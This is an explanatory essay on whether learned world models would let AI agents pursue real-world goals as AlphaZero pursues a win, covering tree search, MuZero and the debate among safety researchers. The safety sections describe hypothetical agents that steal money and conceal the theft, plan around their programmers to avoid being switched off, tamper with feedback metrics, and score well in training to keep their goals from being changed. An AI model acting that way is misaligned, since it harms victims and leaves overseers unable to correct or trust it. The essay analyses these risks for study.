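# Would accurate learned world models let AI agents pursue real-world goals as AlphaZero pursues a win?

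## How AlphaZero uses a simulator to pursue a goal

AlphaZero is a computer program that taught itself to play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) at a level no human can match. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced it in December 2017. Earlier chess programs relied on rules of thumb that strong players helped write. AlphaZero started with only the rules of the game and played random moves at first. After about nine hours of training, it was stronger at chess than Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion.

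AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that tries out sequences of moves in a simulator before the program chooses a move. A simulator is anything the program can use to predict where an action would lead before taking it. For chess, the simulator is the rules of the game written as code, and it makes no errors.

Nobody has such a simulator for the real world. Researchers are trying to build substitutes called world models, which learn to predict what follows from a given situation and action. They disagree about what an accurate world model would change. Some think the lack of a simulator is the main thing preventing AI agents from pursuing real-world goals as effectively, and perhaps as dangerously, as AlphaZero pursues a win. Others think the world is too open-ended for looking ahead to give a decisive advantage, or that agents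 no longer need a separate simulator. Who is right depends on how AlphaZero chooses a move and how much the simulator contributes to that choice.

### Chess in the language of reinforcement learning

AlphaZero uses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and receiving a score. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and Oliehoek, 2024) defines the field's basic terms, which fit chess well.

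The state is the situation at one moment, including everything that bears on what can happen next. In chess, it includes where the pieces are, whether a king may still castle, how often the position has already occurred, and how many moves have passed without a capture or pawn move. The last three matter because they affect which moves are legal or whether the game is a draw. An action is a legal move. The reward is a number the agent receives after an action. AlphaZero receives a reward only when the game ends: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, and −1 for a loss.

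A policy is the rule that proposes actions in a given situation, usually by giving each one a probability. A value function estimates how well things will go from a given situation onward. Since the only reward in chess is the final result, the value of a position is its expected result. A position worth +0.5 to White might be one that White wins half the time and draws the other half. The value depends on who is playing, since a beginner might lose a position that a grandmaster wins easily.

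AlphaZero uses one network for both its policy and its value function. The network takes a position s and outputs move probabilities p and a number v, the expected result.

### How the program chooses a move

AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search before each move, rather than simply playing the move with the highest probability. The search grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position, mostly exploring the branches that look best so far. This is a form of lookahead, which means choosing an action by comparing the predicted consequences of several actions or sequences of actions. Each pass down the tree is one simulation, and AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move during training (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

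The fullest account of the search comes from Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the paper on AlphaZero's Go-playing predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. For every move a from a position s, the program stores three main numbers. P(s,a) is the probability that the network gave the move. N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have passed through it, and Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions those simulations reached. At each step down the tree the program picks the move with the highest score on this formula:

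Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here "total visits" is the sum of N over all the moves available in that position, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The first term favors moves that have turned out well. The second is a bonus for moves that the network gives a high probability but the search has hardly tried. A move's bonus shrinks as the search visits that move and grows slowly while the search visits others.

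The simulator makes the chosen move and produces the next position. The same formula then picks the opponent's reply, and this repeats until the simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, called a leaf. The network evaluates the leaf once, giving move probabilities and a value v. The move probabilities become the P values of the new branches. The program then goes back up the path, adding one to each N and including v in each average Q. If the game is over at the leaf, the program uses the score under the rules instead of v. Because what is good for one player is bad for the other, v changes sign at every turn, as *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) makes explicit.

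When the simulations run out, the program plays the move with the most visits. Visit counts are more reliable than averages because a high average can come from one lucky evaluation, while a move gets many visits only if its average stays high over repeated evaluations.

In an invented example, White is considering two moves: a capture that wins a pawn, with P = 0.8, and a knight sacrifice, with P = 0.2. With c = 1.25, c · P is 1.0 for the capture and 0.25 for the sacrifice. An untried move has Q = 0, and all values are from White's side. The network's preference breaks the initial tie.

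| Simulation | Score of capture | Score of sacrifice | Move tried | Value returned | New average Q of that move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | capture | +0.2 | +0.20 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.25 | capture | −0.4 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.35 | capture | −0.4 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.43 | sacrifice | +0.3 | +0.30 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.55 | sacrifice | +0.5 | +0.40 |
| 6 | 0.36 | 0.59 | sacrifice | +0.4 | +0.40 |

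The capture looks good at first. The second simulation goes one move deeper, to a reply by Black after which the network rates White's position at −0.4, and the capture's average drops to (0.2 − 0.4)/2 = −0.1. By the fourth simulation the capture scores −0.2 + 1.0 · √3/4 = 0.23, while the untried sacrifice scores 0 + 0.25 · √3/1 = 0.43, so the search tries the sacrifice. If the sacrifice keeps returning +0.4, the search follows it through the ninth simulation, giving it six visits to the capture's three. The program would then play the sacrifice, whereas after three simulations it would have played the capture. On the tenth simulation the search would return to the capture, because its bonus has grown enough to raise its score to 0.55, against 0.51 for the sacrifice.

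Real searches change direction in the same way. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, 2018) follows AlphaZero's search tree for one position from a game against Stockfish, from a hundred simulations up to a million. The search explores pushing a pawn to c6, but AlphaZero ends up pushing one to d5.

Averaging also reduces the effect of errors in the network's evaluations. Traditional chess engines use minimax search, which assumes the best play by both sides and carries a single leaf's value up to the root. Silver and colleagues point out in the 2017 paper that this lets the largest evaluation error reach the root, while errors tend to cancel out in an average over many leaves.

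The search also serves as the network's teacher. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game, searching before every move, and records two things for each position: the share of visits that each move received, π, and the eventual result, z. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large network weights. The first part pulls the value estimate toward the actual result. The second pulls the move probabilities toward the conclusions of the search. A better network makes the next round of searches better, and their results train the network again. This spiral has a condition attached, which *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states: the search improves on the policy only as long as the value estimates inside it are accurate enough.

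### What the exact simulator supplies

AlphaZero tolerates frequent mistakes by its network, but it isn't built to handle mistakes about the rules, because its simulator never makes any.

AlphaZero's simulator gives the exact board that a sequence of moves would produce, however long the sequence, whereas a learned model's errors can build up with each step. For this reason, Stein (2018), in *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World*, calls expanding the search tree trivial in chess and Go but extremely difficult for a robot in an unfamiliar building.

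AlphaZero can also fail without doing any harm. It played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, or roughly 1,360 a second, and in the early ones it moved at random. The program can return to any position, too. For each move, it runs 800 simulations from the current position, and a disastrous line in one of them doesn't change the real board.

AlphaZero also has a complete list of options in each position. Its encoding of chess allows for 4,672 conceivable moves, and it uses the rules to exclude the illegal ones. Neither player can make a move outside the remaining list, so the search tree cannot omit a possibility just because nobody thought of it.

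The last contribution is an unambiguous final score. Defining one took some care even in Go. The scoring rules people use give no well-defined result if a game ends before the borders between territories are settled, which can happen in a program's practice games. AlphaGo Zero's designers therefore trained it under a formal scoring rule that gives a definite result for any final board. In tournament games they used the Chinese rules instead.

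The rules do not determine which moves the opponent will choose, so AlphaZero uses its own network to choose them, as if it were playing against itself. This assumption is safe in chess because the game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. With unlimited simulations, the search converges on the result of best play by both sides, and an opponent who falls short of best play can only do worse. AlphaZero can therefore beat a player without a model of that person or any information about them.

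*Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (Quanta Magazine, 2018) quoted Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms, as saying that successes like AlphaZero's all came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world." Finn said simulations could teach a robot arm basic physics but missed the details of contact between surfaces, so even screwing on a bottle cap took practice in the real world.

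### MuZero: a learned model in place of the rules

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero. MuZero searches much as AlphaZero does, but its search uses a model learned from play instead of the game's rules.

MuZero's model has three parts. The first turns the current observation, such as a Go board or the last 32 screens of a video game, into a block of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward. The third produces move probabilities and a value from any hidden state. MuZero's search uses the second part to get the next hidden state, whereas AlphaZero's search applies the rules of the game to get the next board.

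MuZero's hidden states don't have to resemble a board, and the positions of the pieces generally can't be read from them. In training, MuZero feeds its model five successive moves from a game it has played and compares the model's predictions with the record of that game. It compares only the reward, the value and the policy. Machado, in the university lecture course *CMPUT 628 Deep RL*, gives the underlying principle that a model has to be useful, which is a weaker requirement than being accurate.

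AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to generate the position after each move, list the legal moves, and detect the end of the game. MuZero instead uses a learned model to predict what follows each move. It receives a list of legal moves only for the real position at the root of the search tree. Deeper in the tree it doesn't need one, because the network soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its games. The search may continue past checkmate, where the network has learned to keep predicting the same result.

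MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. It also set a new record for average performance across 57 Atari video games, where programs that planned with learned models had previously done poorly. An AlphaZero-style search can evidently use a learned model without losing strength, at least in board games.

But MuZero learned its model from an enormous amount of real play. For each board game, Schrittwieser and colleagues used 1,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games and kept the latest million for training. For each Atari game, the main version of MuZero used 20 billion frames, which is more than ten years of continuous play at the console's normal speed, and a more data-efficient version used 200 million, or about 39 days. All of this play took place in computer programs, which MuZero could restart at will and lose in without consequence. The learned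 model is also less accurate for courses of action unlike those MuZero tends to take, as He and colleagues found in three simpler environments.

### Two uses of a simulator

An agent can use a simulator to train a policy before anything is at stake, and to look ahead from its current situation when it has to make a decision. AlphaZero uses the rules of the game for both. MuZero looks ahead in a learned model instead, but it still practices in the exact game.

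Researchers call the corresponding ways of using a learned model decision-time planning and background planning. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define decision-time planning as a computation that selects a single action for the current state, usually by running the model forward and then discarding the results. In background planning, the agent uses simulated experience to improve a stored value estimate over many states, then consults that estimate when it needs to act.

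A simulator used to train an agent has to cover the range of situations the agent will later meet, but it can be slow because the practice happens in advance. A simulator used for lookahead only has to be right about the situation at hand, including its peculiarities, but it has to produce results before the decision is due. With lookahead, the agent can also take a single step, observe what happens and search again from there, which is known as closed-loop control. Machado counts this replanning as a reason why lookahead copes better with an inaccurate model. AlphaZero also replans after each move, starting a new search once its opponent has replied.

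In chess, the distinction between training in a simulator and looking ahead with one is easy to miss, because the same rules are perfect for both. In other domains, an agent might train for years in a simulator and then act on its policy alone, or it might look ahead in a model that it learned from recordings and never practiced in. "AI agents lack a simulator" therefore combines two claims, that they have none to train in and that they have none to look ahead with, and evidence for one may be only weak evidence for the other.

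### Five marks of AlphaZero-like goal pursuit

An agent pursues a goal as AlphaZero does if it chooses actions by looking ahead toward a fixed outcome, does this well enough to beat the best humans, and does better still with more search. This definition has five parts, and each suggests a test for agents outside games.

1. *A fixed objective over outcomes.* The system rates courses of action by where they end, on a standard that stays the same along the way. One can test this by starting the system from situations it did not choose and watching whether it steers toward the same end. AlphaZero passed a test of this kind when Silver and colleagues made it start from common human openings and from the openings of the 2016 computer championship. It beat Stockfish from both sets.

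2. *Choice by predicted consequences.* If the predictions really drive the choices, then altering or removing them should change what the system does. Without its search, AlphaGo Zero fell from 5,185 to 3,055 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

3. *Acceptance of short-term loss.* The system will make its position worse by the obvious measures when it predicts a larger gain later. AlphaZero gives up pieces early in a game for advantages that pay off only in the long term, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's own announcement, describe.

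4. *Improvement with more search.* The test is to leave the network as it is and allow more time per decision. In chess and shogi AlphaZero's strength rose with its thinking time, and rose faster than that of its conventional rivals.

5. *Reliable superiority to the best humans.* A single upset proves little, so this calls for a long record. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, a match that Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, recounts. AlphaGo Zero then beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none, and AlphaZero won 61 percent of its games against AlphaGo Zero. In chess, where programs had outplayed world champions since 1997, AlphaZero won 155 games out of 1,000 against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest. The superiority is narrow, though: DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

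A system can show some marks of goal pursuit without showing them all. A car's route planner has a fixed objective, compares predicted arrival times and will send a driver away from the destination to reach a faster road, but extra computing time doesn't improve its choice once it has found the best route. AlphaZero's network can propose a knight sacrifice with the search switched off, because training has stored the conclusions of millions of earlier searches in it. Someone who saw only the move could not tell whether lookahead had produced it, and would have to shorten or lengthen the search to see whether the choice changes.

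## The case that a missing simulator is the main barrier

Very little of AlphaZero is specific to chess, since the same search, network design and training loop also work for Go and shogi. So if somebody had a simulator of the real world as good as the rules of a game, the same method might produce an agent that pursued real-world goals equally well. Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

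1. Wherever a program can predict the consequences of its actions, search combined with learned evaluation makes it a strong strategist, and eventually a better one than any human. (Empirical)
2. The search works the same way whatever the objective is. (A fact about the algorithm)
3. Programs have not done this in the real world chiefly because they lacked a predictor that is accurate, cheap to run and easy to reset. (Empirical)
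4. Learned world models are beginning to supply such a predictor. (Empirical, and partly a forecast)
5. Therefore, AI agents will be able to pursue real-world outcomes as AlphaZero pursues checkmate.

The best evidence that search and learned evaluation produce strategic skill comes from games, but mathematics provides some too. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) cites AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs, most of them written by human mathematicians over many years. It generated a hundred million more by interacting with proof-checking software, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In all these cases, though, software could compute exactly what the program's actions led to, so the word "wherever" in the first premise is an extrapolation.

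Anyone can check the second premise by reading the algorithm. The formula AlphaZero uses to choose a branch contains nothing about kings or checkmate. If its designers swapped the rewards for winning and losing, the same program would learn to get itself checkmated, though its network would have to learn new value estimates.

Few people defend the whole argument. Its parts come from researchers who want to train better agents and from AI safety writers who worry about what such agents would do.

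### The cost of trying things out

*World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) gives the most direct defense of the third and fourth premises. Yang, a computer scientist at New York University, thinks researchers already know how to build superhuman agents. They train a large neural network by reinforcement learning in an environment where it can easily try things out. This method worked for Go, olympiad mathematics and competitive programming. When Yang wrote, in February 2026, it had not produced robots that reliably do household chores, AI scientists that make discoveries from start to finish, or replacements for machine-learning engineers. The last example is quickly becoming outdated, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

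Yang's explanation is that interaction takes too long in these fields. A robot can move only as fast as its motors allow. In machine-learning engineering, a single action, such as training a model, can take days, and in science it can take months to find out whether a result holds up.

Slow feedback also makes training unstable. Large reinforcement learning systems usually run many copies of an agent at once, while a central program updates the policy as results come in. If a result takes days to arrive, the policy may have changed many times since the agent acted. To compensate, the training algorithm weights each action by a ratio, the probability that the current policy gives the action divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. Small changes to the policy can compound in this ratio. If every update made some rare action 10 percent more likely, the ratio would be 1.1 after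 one update and about 117 after fifty. Common algorithms are designed for ratios close to one and clip those that stray too far. With very old data, a few samples may dominate the update, or clipping may remove nearly all of the learning signal. Expensive actions also tend to be rare and to have large effects on the reward, so the problem is worst for the most important decisions.

Some actions are quick but too risky to practice. An agent learning to use a computer could practice on somebody's live account, but it might move their money or do something else that nobody can undo.

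Yang considers three existing ways around these problems and finds each inadequate. An agent can imitate human experts, but demonstrations are expensive to collect, and the agent tends to fail in situations they didn't cover. It can learn from a fixed set of past records, but this training is delicate and usually serves only one task. It can also practice in a simulator that engineers wrote by hand, but the simulator's physics and images differ from the real ones, and skills that depend on those differences don't carry over.

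The proposal is to learn the simulator from data and have the agent do most of its practice in this world model. The agent would occasionally act in the real world to collect data and test what it had learned, and these data would improve both the agent and the model. Yang's version of a world model predicts the results of actions, scores them, and generates realistic tasks for practice. In robotics, for instance, a video generator can show what would happen if the arm moved in a certain way, and a vision-language model can judge whether the robot completed its task. In machine-learning engineering, a language model can estimate a proposed solution's performance without running it.

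Such a model would fix stale feedback as well as the expense, because it could return a result before the policy had changed much. But practice in the model is useful only if the model is accurate enough, and Yang's evidence for that is thin. Yang trained video models of four sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, on recordings of robots and people, and found that the larger models had a lower training loss, a measure of prediction error. This suggests that even larger models could reduce the error further, but it doesn't show that an agent trained in the largest model would perform well outside it, which Yang regards as the gold standard for testing a world model. Yang also acknowledges that researchers poorly understand how these models behave in unfamiliar situations, and that agents may learn to exploit their flaws.

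The paper is mostly about training, although it mentions robots that use video models to plan. It therefore supports the claim that agents lack a place to practice better than the claim that they lack a model to plan with. Yang presents better world models partly as a safety measure, since an agent practicing on a copy of a banking website can't lose anyone's savings, and does not argue that they would make agents dangerous.

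### Silver's superlearner and the "era of experience"

David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, is now trying to take the same approach much further. He left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a startup in London. In April the company raised $1.1 billion, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders,' hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). It aims to build what Silver calls a superlearner. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* (Huang and Lin), an announcement by one of the company's investors, describes this as a system that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs. It would learn by acting in simulated worlds designed to teach it, without the usual pretraining on human data.

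Silver avoids human data because he thinks it limits a system to what people already know. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, illustrates the point with the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Expert commentators were sure the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be a key to AlphaGo's victory. If people had graded AlphaGo's moves during training, they might have taught it not to play that one.

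A successful superlearner would be strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce general competence, given a rich enough simulator. But the plan works only if the simulated worlds resemble the real one closely enough for the skills to transfer, and the size of the investment is evidence only that investors think the plan might work.

Silver gave a different account of the main obstacle in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which he wrote with Richard Sutton, another pioneer of reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton divide the recent history of AI into an era of simulation, which produced AlphaZero, an era of human data, which produced large language models, and an era of experience that is about to begin. They agree that the methods of the first era never made it from simulation to reality, but they describe the gap as one between closed problems with a single, precisely defined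 reward and open-ended problems with many seemingly ill-defined rewards. If this is right, a perfect simulator would not be enough, because the agent would still need a way to score the outcomes.

Their solution is to build rewards from measurable quantities. If a user asks for help getting fitter, a neural network might turn the request into a score based on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. For a user learning Spanish, the score might be an exam result. Users would also say how satisfied they were, and the system would use their answers to correct the score over time.

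World models play a smaller but important part in this plan. Silver and Sutton imagine a health assistant deciding whether to recommend a local gym or a health podcast. Its world model would predict how each recommendation would affect the user's sleep and heart rate, and what the user would say next. The assistant could then compare sequences of its own actions, as AlphaZero compares moves. It could also correct the model whenever a prediction turned out wrong. Some steps might do no good or even some harm at first, like AlphaZero's sacrifices, as long as they contributed to long-term success.

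These agents would still learn mostly from the real world, at its speed. Silver and Sutton count this as a safety benefit because the need for physical experience may slow down AI systems that are trying to improve themselves. A new drug, for example, needs trials that nobody can finish overnight. An accurate simulator would weaken that limit, but the coauthors now seem to disagree about whether one is possible. Sutton has since founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed. In the summary of their interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two call synthetic data "a big mistake." They also propose a "big world hypothesis," which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep updating its approximations forever.

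### Why a better model would mean stronger optimization

Some writers on AI safety forums use the same argument as a warning. They point out that a planner searches its model of the world for the plan with the highest predicted score, then carries that plan out. The plan works only to the extent that the model is accurate, so improving the model gives the agent more control over the world, even if its goal and search algorithm stay the same.

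With a perfect model, the plan that scores best in the model also scores best in reality, so more search gives the planner more power over events. If the score were the number of paperclips in the world, a planner with such a model and enough computing power would turn everything within reach into paperclips, including people. When the model is imperfect, searching harder can backfire, because a thorough search is more likely to find a plan that works only in the model.

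The argument may not need a perfect model, though. People steer events with very incomplete models of the world. Companies, for example, keep finding ways to pay less tax by trying something, seeing how the authorities respond, and adjusting. An agent that replans after each step could do the same, as long as its model was good enough to suggest a useful next step and it could recover from its mistakes. But each correction takes time and carries risk in the real world, which nobody can reset after a bad one. Yang wants to avoid that delay and risk, so a model that needs constant correction removes only part of the barrier.

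Jacob Cannell, who has argued that imperfect simulations are good enough, considers an agent with three parts: a learned world model, a planning engine, and a utility function, which scores outcomes. In a simulated world, he supposes, the model could be perfect and programmers could write the utility function by hand. In the real world, the model can be inaccurate, the planning can fall short because computing power is limited, or the utility function can be wrong. Cannell thinks some error in the model and the planning is inevitable, but that it doesn't push the agent toward strong pursuit of the wrong goal. For example, an agent that wants diamonds and has a poor model of geology will dig in the wrong places, but it will still want diamonds.

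This division is useful because the world-model argument concerns only two of the three errors. Better models reduce the first and more computing power reduces the second, but neither reduces the third, the error in scoring outcomes. With both improvements, an agent that scored outcomes badly would become better at bringing about the wrong ones.

The errors are harder to separate than Cannell suggests. If the agent uses a learned predictor to recognize diamonds, a strong search may find situations that the predictor misclassifies as diamonds, and the agent will pursue these as effectively as real ones. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, describes a similar weakness in agents like MuZero. Such an agent usually evaluates a plan with its learned value function, since the actual reward arrives only after it has acted. Training makes the value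 function approximate the reward in familiar situations, but the two can differ in unfamiliar ones, which an inventive planner will often propose. Normally the agent would correct its estimate after acting, but if the plan was to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its own reward, the correction would come too late.

### How lookahead finds harmful steps

Steven Byrnes, who works on giving reinforcement learning agents safe motivations, agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful future systems will resemble MuZero more than today's language models. He strongly disagrees that their plan for building and adjusting rewards would keep such systems under control, partly because a good planner finds steps its designers never considered.

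AlphaZero does a harmless version of this in every game. It protects its queen because positions with a queen more often lead to wins, though nobody programmed it to value a queen above a pawn. Protecting the queen is an instrumental subgoal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues only because it helps with another goal.

One of Byrnes's examples shows how the same thing could happen outside a game. Suppose an agent has the single goal that its user pass a Spanish exam. The score is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so the value of any plan is the predicted chance of a pass. The agent can teach the user itself, but the user would do better with a private tutor, and tutors cost money. With some invented numbers, its world model might make these predictions:

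| Plan | Chance of getting the money | Chance of a pass with the money | Chance of a pass without it | Overall chance of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start teaching now | – | – | 60% | 60% |
| Earn money, then hire a tutor | 90% | 80% | 55% | 77.5% |
| Steal money, then hire a tutor | 95% | 85% | 40% | 82.75% |

Earning the money takes time, so if the attempt fails, the lessons start late and the chance of a pass drops to 55 percent. Stealing is faster and leaves more time with the tutor. If the theft fails, the user finds out, switches the agent off and has to study alone. The agent steals because theft gives the highest overall chance of a pass among the three options, 0.95 × 85 + 0.05 × 40 = 82.75 percent.

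Nothing in this agent's programming refers to money, and it has no desire to harm anyone. It chose theft because its score counts passing the exam but not harm to the victim. Getting caught counts against the plan only because it makes a pass less likely. With these numbers, the agent would earn the money honestly if it thought the theft had less than a five-in-six chance of success. Anything that makes the theft harder to detect also raises the plan's score. If covering its tracks increased the chance of success from 95 to 99 percent, the predicted chance of a pass would rise to 84.55 percent. A longer search would be more likely to find that option.

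Money, more computing power or extra copies of the agent would also have helped if the goal had been fitness or a cleaner house. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal that requires the agent to act later. Safety researchers therefore expect planners with very different goals to share some subgoals.

Programmers can usually fix a badly behaved agent today by switching it off, changing the reward or the training, and trying again. Byrnes thinks this will eventually stop working, because an agent that models the real world well enough will also model its programmers. If they are likely to interfere with its plan, it will plan around them as it would any other obstacle, much as a person packs a lunch because the cafeteria might be closed, in Byrnes's comparison. For example, the agent might hide what it is doing until nobody can stop it.

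The derivation is sound for the agent it describes, but a real agent might lack some of that agent's properties. First, it can take actions such as moving money. Second, it looks far enough ahead for the benefit to appear. If it cared only about the next hour of lessons, raising money for a tutor would be a waste of time. Byrnes accepts that short-term rewards might reduce the danger, but they would also remove the long-term planning that makes these agents attractive. Third, its score leaves out the harm. In this example, a penalty of six percentage points for stealing would be enough to make honest work the better plan, but the designers would have to think of theft in advance, and then of any other harmful plan the search might find.

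A poor world model doesn't make such an agent safe, either. If the true chance of getting away with the theft were 50 percent but the model predicted 95, the agent would steal and get caught half the time. With a more accurate model, it would choose honest work in that case, but it would also steal more successfully in cases where theft would serve its goal better.

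## The case that the real world is too open for lookahead

The agent that stole to pay for a Spanish tutor chose theft because its model predicted a 95 percent chance of getting away with it. Some researchers doubt that any model could make such predictions for plans that run for years and involve many people, because they think the world is too open for lookahead. "Too open" can mean that the world is chaotic, so small measurement errors grow until predictions are useless, that it presents situations and options nobody listed in advance, or that it contains other agents who adapt to a plan once they notice it. A better world model would help with some of these problems more than others.

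### Long-term planners against people with short-term tools

The fullest version of this view is *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, a November 2022 essay by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, then computer scientists at Harvard. They accept, for the sake of argument, that AI will one day far outperform people in many fields, and that some systems will be able to carry out plans lasting years. But they doubt that such systems would defeat humanity.

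Barak and Edelman's argument depends on distinguishing short-term from long-term goals. A short-term goal produces something that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. A long-term goal, such as maximizing a company's value over the next decade, requires a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out. They count winning a chess game as a short-term goal, so by their definitions AlphaZero's success is weak evidence about planning over decades.

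Barak and Edelman argue that humans would lose control only if, in several important fields, the only powerful AIs were ones with long-term goals, so that anyone who used short-term AI alone would fall badly behind. Otherwise people could defend themselves with AI engineers, security testers and analysts that have no long-term goals. The relevant contest is therefore between a long-term AI and people assisted by short-term AI. Barak and Edelman imagine two competing companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other made up entirely of AI. They ask how much the all-AI company would gain from its AI chief executive.

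People who hold this view expect lookahead to gain little, mainly because extra intelligence helps less the further ahead an agent looks. Over a few days or weeks, a forecaster with more skill and data can do much better than a simple rule, such as predicting the long-run average. Further out, uncertainty grows until even the best forecaster can only match the rule.

Barak and Edelman see a similar pattern in human careers. On the Swedish army's entrance tests, men who became doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average. Those who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above, though they earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leading a company, chief executives would come from the top 0.1 percent, or about three standard deviations above average.

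Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who wrote a long reply to the essay, considered this its weakest part, with good reason. Chief executives also need experience and abilities that the test doesn't measure, and selecting for those lowers their average score on the test. And the scores aren't evidence about a system far outside the human range.

The essay contrasts two ways of using AI to run a company. An AI adviser simulates a decision's effects and explains how the decision would improve a measure people understand. It might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and a person would decide whether to do so. An AI chief executive would follow a strategy that made sense only as part of an enormous tree of moves and countermoves, like some queen sacrifices in chess. Nobody could check the strategy partway through, and the company would lose the benefits if it stopped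 early, so the board would have to trust the AI blindly. Barak and Edelman find little evidence that such strategies work outside games. They doubt that searching deeper in a simulator would give an AI a large advantage over people with AI advisers, though they don't object to simulators themselves, since the adviser uses one too.

They also expect long-term planners to be hard to train. Suppose an agent receives a reward only after H steps, and each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end. Its chance of reaching the reward is (1 − p)^H. If p is 1 percent, the agent gets through 100 steps about 37 percent of the time, but through 1,000 steps only once in about 23,000 attempts, so it has almost no successes to learn from. AlphaZero was easier to train because chess offers few moves in each position and a program can return to any position to try a different move.

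But p can fall. An agent that first learns from human examples makes fewer fatal mistakes, and if p drops to 0.1 percent, it gets through 1,000 steps about 37 percent of the time. To get ten times as far, an agent has to make fatal mistakes a tenth as often. That is demanding, but the required reliability grows in proportion to the number of steps, not exponentially.

Some of the essay's premises are out of date. In 2022, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games, the most exciting results came from other kinds of training, and AI could not replace a software engineer. Since then, AlphaProof has used reinforcement learning to reach medal standard in olympiad mathematics, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. The training problem is evidently less severe than it looked. But Barak and Edelman classed software as short-term work and expected AI to surpass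 people at it, so this progress doesn't contradict their main claim. Nobody has had time to test that claim on a strategy that takes a decade to produce results.

Christiano agreed that short, well-defined tasks would probably suit AI best, but pointed out that an AI could become dangerous without being better than people at long-range planning. Suppose a company trains an AI to write software and rewards it for results measured soon after release, such as the number of complaints received in the first hour. Training then favors both code that works and code that deletes complaints. If the company discovers the tampering weeks later and trains the AI not to repeat it, the AI may learn to stop tampering, or it may learn to tamper only in ways that nobody will ever discover. In the second case, the company has accidentally trained a short-term system to pursue long-term outcomes. Christiano's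 rough guess was a 40 percent chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using the techniques of the time.

In Christiano's other scenario, an AI happens to acquire a long-term goal during training. It then has a reason to score well, because a high score keeps further training from changing the goal. Its developers could not easily tell it apart from an AI that only wanted a high score. Christiano gave about a 25 percent chance that this would become a serious problem and resist simple fixes.

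Both scenarios weaken the argument that people could defend themselves with short-term tools, because the tools may become untrustworthy. Barak replied that a company would divide the work among separate AIs, rewarding one for writing code and another for finding bugs in it, and would judge them by simple measures. Christiano liked the idea but was unsure how far it would scale. People might end up settling disputes between AIs that have much more expertise than they do.

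### How chaos limits the horizon

The idea that foresight runs out at some horizon has a precise form in the mathematics of chaos. A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. If a forecaster's first measurement is off by δ₀, the error after a time t is roughly

δ(t) = δ₀ · e^(λt)

where λ sets how fast errors grow. The forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size Δ. Setting δ(t) equal to Δ and solving for the time gives the horizon:

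T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ₀)

The error doubles every (ln 2)/λ. Measuring ten times as precisely adds (ln 10)/λ to the horizon, which is ln 10/ln 2, or about 3.3, doubling times. It adds the same amount whether the original measurement was crude or superb. If errors double every day and a half, for example, the horizon grows like this:

| Initial error, as a fraction of Δ | Doublings until the forecast is useless | Horizon |
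|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 6.6 | 10 days |
| 1/1,000 | 10.0 | 15 days |
| 1/10,000 | 13.3 | 20 days |
| 1/100,000,000 | 26.6 | 40 days |

The last measurement is a million times as precise as the first, but the horizon is only four times as long.

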